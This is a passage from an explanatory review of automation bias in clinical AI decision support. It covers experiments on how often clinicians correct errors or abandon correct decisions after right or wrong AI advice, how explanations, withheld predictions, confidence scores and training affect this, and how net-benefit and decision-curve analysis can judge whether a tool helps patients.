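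Advice can also raise confidence, whether or not it is right. The average confidence rating in Goddard's experiment rose from 4.36 before the advice to 4.54 after it, and it rose for the changed prescriptions too. The pathology experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study rated their confidence at 3.30 out of 5 without AI and 3.64 with it. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They were somewhat more confident with the tool (p = 0.058), but their confidence did not vary with the tool's accuracy. A doctor who has made a negative switch may therefore feel surer of the wrong answer than of the right one it replaced, and may be less likely to catch the mistake later.

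Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far each expert moved towards the AI's estimate, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (adopting it completely). Experts who had been more confident in their unaided estimates moved slightly less, by 0.03 for each point of confidence. Those who were more confident in their final estimates had moved further, by 0.08 per point, but they may have felt surer because their answer was now close to the AI's, rather than moved because they were confident. Both results include movement towards good and bad advice.

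### Trust in the tool

In Goddard's study, the 18 doctors who said they trusted the tool they had just used changed significantly more prescriptions than the 8 who said they distrusted it. Trust in decision-support tools in general made no detectable difference to how often doctors changed their prescriptions.

The doctors rated their trust in the tool after finishing all 20 cases, so it's unclear whether they trusted it before they took its advice. Someone who had taken a lot of the advice might well have then rated the tool as trustworthy. Goddard suggests that asking about trust at every case would have been a better test.

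She also tested an older theory that people rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Doctors with high trust and low confidence did switch most, and those with low trust and high confidence switched least. However, only trust had a statistically significant effect, and the combination had no effect beyond those of trust and confidence separately. With only 26 doctors divided into four groups, the analysis could have missed real effects.

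In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, higher trust was associated with following both right and wrong advice. If the same is true of clinicians, lowering their trust would prevent some negative switches but also some corrections.

### Experience

More experienced doctors in Goddard's study changed fewer prescriptions, with a correlation of −0.61 between years of practice and number of changes. They were not noticeably more confident, so confidence does not explain the difference. They were not clearly more accurate either. The correlation between experience and accuracy was 0.23 before the advice and −0.19 after it, and neither figure differs reliably from zero. The change of sign would be consistent with experienced doctors rejecting corrections that less experienced colleagues accepted.

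Rosbach and colleagues found a similar pattern among pathology experts grouped into four levels of experience. At each higher level, experts moved 0.06 less towards the AI's estimate, on a measure that averaged about 0.5. This result, too, combines responses to right and wrong advice.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, doctors diagnosed ear diseases from images and then saw an AI's diagnosis. When the AI disagreed with them, professors accepted its diagnosis 66% of the time, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. When professors rejected it, they were right in 11 of 26 cases, compared with 8 of 48 for junior residents. Professors were therefore more selective than junior residents, but they were still wrong in most cases where they overruled the AI.

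Across all 1,300 assessments in that experiment, doctors corrected 384 errors and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. The AI's advice matched 33 of those 46, so wrong advice cannot have caused most of the losses.

Two other experiments provide some evidence that experience protects against wrong advice in particular. When the X-ray AI tested by Rainey and colleagues was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points and qualified radiographers' by 4.3. When it was right, the two groups gained about the same, 13.0 and 14.7 points. The figures for wrong advice rest on only 92 final decisions, and the unaided baseline is again a poor one. In the eardrum experiment, experience gave modest protection, with a loss rate of about 47% for the most experienced doctors and 54% for all participants.

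### Difficulty and time pressure

Goddard found no significant difference in the number of negative switches between medium and hard cases. But doctors had fewer correct decisions to lose on the hard cases, so they could still have lost a larger share of them. For example, if they were initially right on 60% of medium cases and 40% of hard ones, an equal number of negative switches would mean a loss rate 1.5 times as high on the hard cases.

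In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, experts made 280 estimates with the ten-second countdown and 280 without it, and made 19 negative switches (about 7%) in each condition. The errors after a negative switch were larger with the countdown, with final estimates an average of 27.8 percentage points from the reference value, compared with 19.4 points without it.

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but they did not test the difference statistically. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −4 to 21 points even if the 38 estimates are treated as independent, so the difference could be due to chance.

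The experts did move further towards the AI's estimate when they were rushed, averaging 0.54 on the movement scale compared with 0.48. This may have been sensible, since the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points without AI but only from 11.7 to 12.2 with it. Relying more on a reasonably accurate tool can compensate for having less time to look, even though it makes the tool's mistakes more influential. A countdown also only partly reproduces the pressure of a busy clinic, which usually comes from the number of cases, as Rosbach and colleagues point out.

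### When caution lowers accuracy

Clinicians who follow advice less often tend to make fewer negative switches, so an obvious remedy is to warn them to be careful. In the earlier example, the doctor is right in 60 of 100 cases and the tool in 80, and the tool could correct the doctor in 32 cases and mislead the doctor in 12. The table compares two ways the doctor might respond to a warning.

| Per 100 cases | No warning | More cautious about all advice | More cautious about wrong advice only |
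|---|---|---|---|
| Correction rate | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Loss rate | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Positive switches | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| Negative switches | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Correct after advice | 70 | 65 | 73 |

General caution halves the negative switches but lowers accuracy by 5 points, because the doctor also misses eight corrections. Counting only negative switches would make the warning look successful. Caution that reduces negative switches and corrections in the same proportion raises accuracy only if the tool was already causing more errors than it corrected.

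A change to a tool or how people use it should therefore lower the loss rate without lowering the correction rate so much that the benefit is cancelled. Few experiments report both rates, but many report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, which is the next best evidence.

### Explanations

Goddard asked the doctors in her study what mattered in the design of a decision-support tool. They mentioned a rationale for the advice seven times, more than anything else, and accuracy four times. If a tool shows the reasons for its advice, clinicians might be able to see when those reasons are bad.

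In an experiment published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant assessed patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). According to The Hospitalist, they saw two cases without AI, then six with an AI's predictions, and then one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps of the areas of the chest X-ray that had influenced the AI.

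Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which the researchers thought would make the fault obvious.

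| Change from unaided accuracy of 73% | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased models. Most of that harm came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients did not have, which lowered specificity. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the explanations had "seemingly no effect" on overreliance.

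Clinicians did not record a diagnosis before seeing each prediction, so we can estimate only a minimum loss rate, as with Lyell's students. If the cases were equally difficult, that minimum was 15% without heatmaps and 12% with them. The heatmaps may have helped slightly with both kinds of advice, but the effects were small compared with the damage from a bad model.

Other experiments also found that explanations added little beyond the prediction itself. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% with its explanations as well. The last increase was not statistically significant, and it could have come from practice because the surgeons went through the three conditions in that order.

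In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI support raised clinicians' average accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, although 31 of 109 participants did worse with it. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further, but clinicians became more trusting and confident. Average accuracy could stay the same if explanations led clinicians both to correct more errors and to abandon more correct decisions. Chanda and colleagues saw this pattern when a citation seemed to support the advice.

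Clinicians may also ignore explanations. In *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (2025), 42 British clinicians decided whether patients on intravenous antibiotics could safely change to oral treatment. They opened the AI's explanations only 9% of the time, yet they were able to recognise and ignore incorrect advice. Unlike Goddard's doctors, they could reread the usual clinical information, which may have been more useful for checking the advice than the explanations were.

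### Withholding doubtful predictions

A tool could avoid misleading clinicians by showing no prediction when it is likely to be wrong. Computer scientists call this selective prediction. They have usually evaluated it in simulations that assume a clinician who receives no prediction will decide as if the tool did not exist.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states. The patients again had respiratory failure, and the clinicians decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For 125 clinicians, the AI always showed its three predictions. For the other 134, it withheld any prediction the researchers had marked as potentially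 harmful and instead showed a message that the model "defers to you".

The results below cover only the decisions for which the researchers had marked the AI's prediction as potentially harmful.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False positives (treated without needing it) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| False negatives (needed treatment but did not get it) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

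Withholding the predictions removed almost all of the extra false positives but none of the extra false negatives. Clinicians left patients untreated as often when they saw a message in place of the predictions as when they saw the predictions themselves, most of which were wrong. Accuracy regained 5 of the 12 points lost, and the remaining difference from unaided accuracy was not statistically significant.

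When the model showed no prediction for a disease, some clinicians may have taken this as a sign that the disease was absent. All of them had ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but may not have kept this in mind. The diseases still on the screen may also have come to mind more easily than the hidden one. Either mistake could leave a patient without necessary treatment, and Jabbour and colleagues suggest that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in respiratory failure. The unaided cases always came first, so tiredness or haste could also account for part of the difference.

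The extra false negatives occurred mainly among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice. When the AI withheld its prediction, their false-negative rate was 13 points above the unaided level, compared with 2 points for the 78 who had used such a tool. The researchers did not test this difference statistically, and the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians.

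#### The cost in missed corrections

The experiment provides little evidence about the correction rate, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. They withheld every wrong prediction and a few right ones, so 11% of the withheld predictions were right. A real tool would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, and would withhold more right ones.

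Withholding a wrong prediction can prevent a negative switch, but withholding a right one can prevent a correction. Suppose a clinician is right 60% of the time without advice, corrects 50% of their errors after seeing a right prediction, and abandons 35% of their correct decisions after seeing a wrong one. A tool withholds 20 predictions, 10 right and 10 wrong. If the clinician's errors are independent of the tool's, the clinician would be right in 6 of the 10 cases with wrong predictions and would have abandoned about 2 of those correct decisions after seeing the advice. The clinician would be wrong in 4 of the 10 cases with right predictions and would have corrected 2. Withholding the predictions therefore prevents about two negative switches and two positive ones, so accuracy hardly changes.

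In general, withholding a prediction raises expected accuracy only if its chance of being right is below the break-even advice accuracy, which is about 51% here. For a clinician who is right 90% of the time and switches at the same rates, the threshold would be 86%. A tool that withholds the same predictions from everyone may therefore protect experts but deprive less accurate colleagues of useful advice. These thresholds assume that a withheld prediction does not influence clinicians, but it apparently did in the experiment.

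### Showing the tool's confidence

A tool can show a confidence level with each prediction instead of hiding the doubtful ones. Clinicians could then accept high-confidence advice and check the rest, which might lower the loss rate with few corrections lost. This works only if the confidence level is lower when the prediction is wrong.

The X-ray AI tested by Rainey and colleagues often gave no warning that its diagnosis might be wrong. It reported 99.3% confidence in a wrong diagnosis for one examination and 83.6% confidence in a right diagnosis for another, so anyone who relied on the percentages would have trusted the wrong diagnosis more. Participants saw the percentage and the diagnosis together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

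Jabbour and colleagues displayed each prediction as a score from 0 to 100, on a coloured bar running from "unlikely" to "likely". Clinicians should have been able to read a score near 50 as a sign that the model was unsure. Clinicians who saw the potentially harmful predictions still did much worse than those without AI, so a graded score was not enough to protect them.

In the follow-up trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians scored higher when they saw ratings of each recommendation's likely accuracy. This improvement could be because they abandoned fewer correct decisions, corrected more wrong ones, or both.

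### Deciding before seeing the advice

Requiring a first decision makes clinicians think about the case before they see the tool's advice. When the veterinary radiologists studied by Fogliato and colleagues had to answer first, they seemed to abandon fewer right answers after wrong advice but also to accept fewer corrections, though the differences were small and uncertain. If the AI is right on most findings, a small drop in the rate of accepted corrections can outweigh a larger drop in the rate of abandoned right answers.

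Other research suggests that when clinicians have to answer before seeing advice, they can correct considerably fewer of their errors. Spitzer and colleagues cite evidence that diagnostic suggestions clearly improve accuracy if physicians see them before forming a hypothesis, but help very little afterwards. The dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues also had to answer first, and their low correction rate fits this pattern, but no comparison group saw the advice from the start.

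When the advice comes from a language model, the clinician's first answer can change it. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which an AI gave either the first or the second opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI went first and in 48% when it went second. The overlap in recommended next steps also rose, from 24% to 52%.

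Some of those repeated diagnoses may have been right. But an AI that repeats a clinician's mistake cannot correct it, and its agreement may make the clinician more confident. Nearly all the clinicians in both groups said seeing the AI's recommendations increased their confidence in their own diagnoses. A simple precaution would be to record the clinician's first decision without showing it to the AI.

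### Prompts to reconsider

Software could display "Are you sure?" whenever a clinician changes an answer to match its advice. The doctors in Goddard's study made 68 positive and 27 negative switches. If such a prompt had led them to reverse a third of each, it would have prevented 9 negative switches and undone about 23 positive ones. To raise accuracy, it would have had to reverse negative switches at more than two and a half times the rate of positive ones.

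Prompting doctors who reject advice might have helped more. Doctors kept a wrong decision despite correct advice in about 113 cases, and kept a correct decision despite wrong advice in about 52. A prompt after each refusal would therefore have given them roughly twice as many chances to correct an error as to create one, though it would probably have caused more negative switches. With a less accurate tool or more accurate doctors, the chances to create an error could outnumber the chances to correct one.

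Repeating the relevant facts about the patient would probably work better than either general prompt. If a patient with Lyme disease is pregnant, a reminder of the pregnancy gives the doctor a reason to reject wrong advice to prescribe doxycycline, but no reason to reject correct advice to prescribe amoxicillin. Such reminders could therefore lower the loss rate without discouraging corrections.

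### Training and feedback

Lyell and colleagues warned their students, and participants in Qazi's first trial took an AI course, but wrong advice still did considerable harm in both experiments. Neither had a comparison group that could show whether the warning or the course reduced the harm.

Cusacovich and colleagues mention work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when they are trained to use AI. That larger benefit could come entirely from accepting more good advice. To find out whether training also helps people resist bad advice, researchers would need to give trained and untrained clinicians the same mixture of right and wrong recommendations and report how often each group follows each kind.

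Clinicians might learn where a tool fails by using it, especially if they find out the right answer after each case. Without that feedback, they can only judge the tool by whether its advice seems plausible. Participants in the study by Rainey and colleagues never learned the right answers, yet their average trust fell during the experiment from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers. Their growing doubt was reasonable, since the AI was right on only 57% of the examinations. With a much better tool, the same loss of trust could do more harm by causing missed corrections than good by preventing negative switches.

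## Judging whether a tool is a net benefit

The experiments so far don't directly show how a tool would affect a particular hospital's patients. Many of the researchers chose how often the advice would be wrong, and nearly all counted a trivial error the same as a dangerous one. A hospital deciding whether to buy a tool can still use their results if it adjusts for the tool's real error rate and for the harm each kind of error does.

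### Adjusting to the real rate of wrong advice

Let *U* be clinicians' accuracy without the tool, *Ac* their accuracy when its advice is correct and *Aw* their accuracy when its advice is wrong. If the advice is wrong in a share *e* of cases,

accuracy with the tool = (1 − *e*) × *Ac* + *e* × *Aw*.

This is higher than *U* as long as

*e* < (*Ac* − *U*) ÷ (*Ac* − *Aw*).

The limit is the break-even advice accuracy expressed as an error rate. Calculating it doesn't require counting switches, so it also works for experiments where first decisions weren't recorded.

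In the simple scenarios that Lyell and colleagues gave their students, 54.2% noticed the dangerous drug without software, 92.5% with correct alerts and 20.8% with incorrect ones. On these figures, the software would help students catch more dangerous drugs overall unless it failed to flag more than about 53% of them, which is (92.5 − 54.2) ÷ (92.5 − 20.8).

That limit is surprisingly generous, partly because it doesn't count errors on safe drugs. After incorrect alerts, 69.2% of students left out safe drugs, compared with 3.3% without software. If the two kinds of error count equally, the limit falls to about 27%.

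It also leaves out how rare dangerous prescriptions are. Every scenario in the experiment contained one, whereas most real prescriptions are safe. Suppose doctors who behave like these students write 1,000 prescriptions, 20 of them dangerous, and the software flags 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 49 of the 980 safe ones. With the software, the doctors would catch about 6 more dangerous prescriptions than they would alone, but they would also wrongly withhold about 32 more safe drugs. Whether the software is a net benefit depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

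The formula assumes that *Ac* and *Aw* stay the same when the error rate changes, but *Aw* may fall if people check a more accurate tool less carefully. A lower *Aw* would make little difference in this case, because the limit would still be 41% even if students had missed every dangerous drug that the software missed.

Behaviour also changes with time. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Tan (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking so carefully. In either case, values of *Ac* and *Aw* from the first months would have been out of date by the second year.

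Another assumption is that clinicians would do equally well alone on the cases the tool gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Lyell and colleagues made sure of this by assigning scenarios at random, but real tools tend to fail on harder cases. In the Madrid experiment with simulated consultations, some doctors did not see the tool's suggestions, so the effect of seeing them can be estimated separately for correct and wrong suggestions. Seeing a correct suggestion raised the accuracy of the first diagnosis by about 18 percentage points, and seeing a wrong one lowered it by about the same amount. The limit was therefore close to 50%, and the tool was wrong in 38% of consultations. The estimate is based on small numbers, so the true limit could be well above or below 50%.

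### Four kinds of switch in diagnosis

When the question is whether a patient has a disease, both positive and negative switches come in two kinds.

| Patient | Before advice | After advice | Kind of switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | Clinician says no | Clinician says yes | Disease found (positive) |
| Has the disease | Clinician says yes | Clinician says no | Disease lost (negative) |
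| Does not have it | Clinician says yes | Clinician says no | False alarm removed (positive) |
| Does not have it | Clinician says no | Clinician says yes | False alarm created (negative) |

Accuracy gives a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy the same weight, but a missed cancer usually harms the patient more. A tool can therefore lower accuracy and still do good if it prevents enough missed cancers.

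To compare the errors, suppose that treating a patient who has the disease brings a benefit *P*, and treating a patient who does not have it does harm *L*. "Treatment" here can be any action that follows a positive diagnosis, including a biopsy. For a patient whose risk of disease is *p*, treatment is worthwhile if *p* × *P* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*. Let *t* be the risk at which the two sides are equal. Then

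*L* ÷ *P* = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*),

which is how *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the weight. A doctor who would order a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer, but not below, is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

Vickers and Elkin built a measure on this idea in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Net benefit is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives multiplied by *t* ÷ (1 − *t*), all divided by the number of patients. Advice changes the true positives by the diseases found minus the diseases lost, and the false positives by the alarms created minus the alarms removed. For *N* patients, therefore,

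change in net benefit = [(found − lost) − (created − removed) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)] ÷ *N*.

#### A worked example

Suppose clinicians use a tool on 1,000 patients. They find 12 cases of disease that they would have missed and miss 4 that they had first diagnosed correctly. They also correct 30 false alarms but make 60 new ones. That makes 42 positive switches and 64 negative ones, so accuracy falls by 2.2 percentage points.

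There are also 8 more true positives and 30 more false positives. The table shows what that is worth at different thresholds.

| Risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile | A missed case is as bad as | Change in net benefit, per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 false alarms | +6.4 |
| 10% | 9 | +4.7 |
| 20% | 4 | +0.5 |
| 30% | 2.3 | −4.9 |
| 50% | 1 | −22 |

At a threshold of 10%, the tool does as much good as finding 4.7 more cases per 1,000 patients with no extra false alarms. At 30% it does more harm than good. The change in net benefit is zero when *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) is 8 ÷ 30, so the break-even threshold is about 21%. The last row is the same as the change in accuracy, because a missed case and a false alarm lower accuracy by the same amount.

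These results are also uncertain. If the switches are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain at the 10% threshold runs from about −3 to +13 per 1,000, even with 1,000 patients in the study. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, argue that such uncertainty should not usually determine whether to use a tool. Someone choosing between two bus routes home should take the one that has been faster on average, even if the difference is not statistically significant. This reasoning is sensible when both options are already available and cost the same, but it is less convincing when a hospital would have to buy a tool and retrain its staff.

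#### Choosing the threshold

The threshold is a value judgement, and doctors and patients will disagree about it. Researchers can therefore calculate net benefit over a range of thresholds that reasonable people might hold. If the tool has a higher net benefit than the alternatives across the whole range, the disagreement does not change the conclusion.

The range is hard to choose. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) suggested 10% to 40% for a prostate biopsy. In 2019, Vickers and colleagues considered any threshold above 20% unreasonable for high-grade prostate cancer. If the invented tool above advised on prostate biopsies, it would be worthwhile across the plausible part of the later range but would fail in nearly two-thirds of the earlier one. Researchers should settle the range before they see the results.

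The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients and lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth. If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, the drug is worthwhile only for patients whose heart attack risk is at least 10%. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. A more effective treatment can therefore make the same pattern of switches more worthwhile, even if the tool stays the same.

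Using a tool takes time and attention. One way to account for this is to ask how many patients a clinician would be willing to run through a perfect tool to find one case, and to subtract one divided by that number from the net benefit. If the answer is 500, the deduction is 2 per 1,000 patients, which would reduce the gain in the example from 4.7 to 2.7.

#### How common the disease is

Researchers often include more patients with the disease than a clinic would see, to have enough cases to study, and this makes a tool look better at finding disease than it would be in practice. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients in the example had the disease, and a hospital used the tool for screening, where only 10 in 1,000 have it. If clinicians switched at the same rates in patients with and without the disease, the tool would add 0.8 true positives and 33 false positives per 1,000 patients. The break-even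 threshold would drop from 21% to 2.4%, so the tool would be worthwhile only if a missed case were at least 41 times as bad as a false alarm.

#### Switches by pathologists

In *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists read slides with and without an AI, at least four weeks apart. They looked for cancer in biopsies and in frozen sections, which are slides prepared quickly during surgery. They also judged whether any cancer remained after chemotherapy.

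| Per 100 readings | Biopsies | Frozen sections | After chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 2.6 | 1.3 | 6.2 |
| False alarms removed | 6.6 | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| New errors of either kind | About 0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

For the slides taken after chemotherapy, net benefit rose at every threshold, because the cancers found and the false alarms removed each outnumbered all the new errors. The result for the frozen sections is less clear. Xu and colleagues describe the new errors, 2.1% of readings, as "newly misclassified", which probably means false alarms. If so, the AI helped at any threshold. If they were all cancers that pathologists had first identified correctly, they would have lost more cancers than they found, and the AI would have been worthwhile only at thresholds above about 10%. Errors in so few readings can change the conclusion, so researchers should always report whether new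 errors are missed cases or false alarms.

The AI was right about all 100 biopsies, so the pathologists never received wrong advice on them. Although the biopsy result looks the best, we can't infer from the absence of new errors how they would have responded to wrong advice.

False positives and false negatives can also increase together. In the respiratory failure experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, harmful predictions increased both, so they reduced net benefit at every threshold. Withholding these predictions removed only the extra false positives.

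#### Another meaning of net benefit

Huang and colleagues use the term "net benefit" differently, for the share of wrong diagnoses that doctors corrected minus the share of right diagnoses that they abandoned. They found that it was positive for every specialist. But the two shares have different denominators. A doctor who is right in 90 of 100 cases, corrects 30% of the errors and abandons 10% of the right answers would score +20 points, despite correcting 3 diagnoses and abandoning 9 right ones. A positive score did mean that accuracy rose for Huang's junior specialists, who were wrong about two-thirds of the time before seeing advice, but it may not for more accurate doctors.

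### Decisions with more than two outcomes

A single threshold works when the choice is whether or not to treat, but not for prescribing, where a wrong drug may be slightly less effective than the best one or may kill the patient. *A proposal for using benefit-risk methods* describes a more general approach, in which the probability of each outcome is multiplied by a weight for its importance, and the total for harms is subtracted from the total for benefits.

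Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, used such weights to grade medical advice from language models. They drew 100 cases from doctors' real requests for a specialist's opinion, and physicians rated how much harm each possible action, or failure to act, could do. A moderate error counts 8 times as much as a mild one, and a severe error 24 times as much.

Goddard did not grade the switches in her prescribing experiment by severity. If all 68 positive switches corrected mild errors, and a severe error counts as 24 mild ones, two severe errors among the 27 negative switches would be enough to make the total harm greater than the total benefit (25 × 1 + 2 × 24 = 73, against 68). But some of the 68 corrections may have prevented severe harm, which would make the benefit larger. With so few severe errors on either side, the result would depend largely on chance, so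 studies of rare but serious harm need many more patients than studies of accuracy.

Wu and colleagues chose the ratio of 1 to 8 to 24 because it gave a stable ranking of models. It is not based on how patients would trade one harm against another, so anyone using it to judge a tool should check whether other plausible weights lead to the same conclusion.

Even in diagnosis, giving every missed case the same weight is a simplification. In a study by Povyakalo and colleagues, mammography prompts helped weaker readers find relatively easy cancers but led the best readers to miss difficult ones. If the easy cancers would have been obvious at the next screening, finding them early was worth less than finding the same number of difficult ones.

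### What to compare the tool with

So far the comparison has been with the same clinician working alone. That comparison is right if the hospital would otherwise do nothing, but hospitals often have other options.

One alternative to having a clinician use the tool is to use the tool alone. Xu and colleagues report accuracy for clinicians alone, the tool alone, and clinicians using the tool, giving equal weight to the group of cases with the condition and the group without it.

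| | Pathologist alone | Pathologist with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsies | 88.4% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Frozen sections | 90.0% | 95.9% | 95.5% |
| After chemotherapy | 87.0% | 91.8% | 87.8% |

The AI improved the pathologists' accuracy on all three tasks. Compared with the AI alone, pathologists using it were slightly less accurate on biopsies, almost equally accurate on frozen sections and clearly more accurate only on slides taken after chemotherapy. Guo and colleagues would count only the last result as a real gain from combining the two, because their baseline is whichever of the person or the AI performs better alone.

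A perfect score on 100 biopsies is weak evidence that an AI can work unsupervised. Xu and colleagues also tested whether the AI could exclude benign biopsies from routine review. They chose a cut-off that excluded no cancers in their existing data, then applied it to new patients without affecting their care. Of the new biopsies the AI would have excluded, 4.7% were malignant. Xu and colleagues call the exclusions safe, but few patients would accept a 1 in 21 chance of a missed cancer to save a pathologist time.

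A clinician's time also has value, however. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) compares an AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with AI. Each arrangement scores higher when its stated probability of disease is closer to the truth, and loses a fixed amount if it involves a radiologist. With no deduction for the radiologist's time, choosing the best arrangement for each case scored 0.025 more than using the best single arrangement throughout. With a deduction of 0.05 per case, the advantage fell to 0.010, and with larger deductions the best choice was the AI alone. The result depends on valuing a radiologist's time in units of diagnostic error, which few hospitals have tried to do.

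The physicians studied by Wu and colleagues also did better with AI but worse than many AI systems did alone. In a 2026 experiment, 101 American generalists each wrote management plans for six cases, two with ordinary resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with anything they liked. They wrote better plans when they had the model, but they often left out its good recommendations. On average, they exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case. If they had added everything it recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or the model's. This suggests that missed corrections were the main problem, although the researchers did not ask for a plan before the physicians saw the advice.

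A tool can also be compared with a second clinician, since doctors already ask colleagues for opinions, and colleagues can be wrong too. In the experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a computer. A hospital that rejected a tool because it caused negative switches, and used second opinions instead, might therefore get just as many. A fair test would give some clinicians the tool and others a colleague's opinion on the same cases, then compare positive switches, negative switches and the time each kind of advice takes.

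Whether a tool is a net benefit can depend greatly on the alternative. For patients who would wait months to see a specialist, the realistic alternative may be no advice at all. Wu and colleagues found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases if the doctor took no action, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the language models they tested. These figures come from ratings of written plans for cases difficult enough to need a specialist, so they are not rates of actual injury.

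### Outcomes in practice

These calculations predict what a tool will do, but a randomised trial in routine care measures its effect directly. The largest such trial so far in this field is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its main results.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, the standard method. In the other group, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

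| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome, shown in the first row, was interval cancers, which appear between screenings, often because radiologists missed them earlier or because they grew quickly. They were 12% less common with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and the trial showed this. It was not large enough to show that AI reduced interval cancers, as the researchers acknowledge in comments quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

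The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant and came with no loss of specificity, so net benefit went up at any threshold if every cancer found was worth finding. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, while interval cancers fell only from about 93 to 82. Without AI, most of the 76 extra cancers would therefore probably have been found after the trial's two-year follow-up, or never. Finding them early may have saved lives, but some might never have made the woman ill. Reassuringly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for those still confined to the ducts or lobules, which are more likely to be harmless.

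The AI also reduced radiologists' readings by 44% in an earlier analysis, according to ecancer. If results were equal, that reduction alone could justify using the AI where radiologists are scarce.

The trial did not count switches, because nobody recorded what each radiologist would have decided without the AI. Wrong marks may have led some radiologists to dismiss cancers they had noticed, though the extra cancers found elsewhere would have more than offset these losses. A screening service deciding whether to adopt the whole system does not need to know whether this happened. A service that wanted only the marks, without the sorting into one or two readings, could not rely on the trial, because it tested both together. A service would also need new evidence if the AI or the radiologists' habits changed substantially.

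Where no trial exists, hospitals sometimes monitor whether a tool's predictions remain accurate after they start using it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a harmful tool can pass this check by making its own predictions come true. If a model predicts that certain patients will die even with intensive treatment, doctors may stop offering them that treatment. More of those patients then die, which makes the model look accurate. Only a comparison of patients' outcomes with and without the model would reveal the harm.

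Follow-up in routine care can also be hard to interpret. In Goldsmith-Pinkham and Tan's study, radiologists sometimes diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged. When these patients had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54% of cases that there was no clot. Some of the first diagnoses may have been false alarms, but treatment could also have cleared a real clot before the second scan.

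### Harm caused and harm left uncorrected

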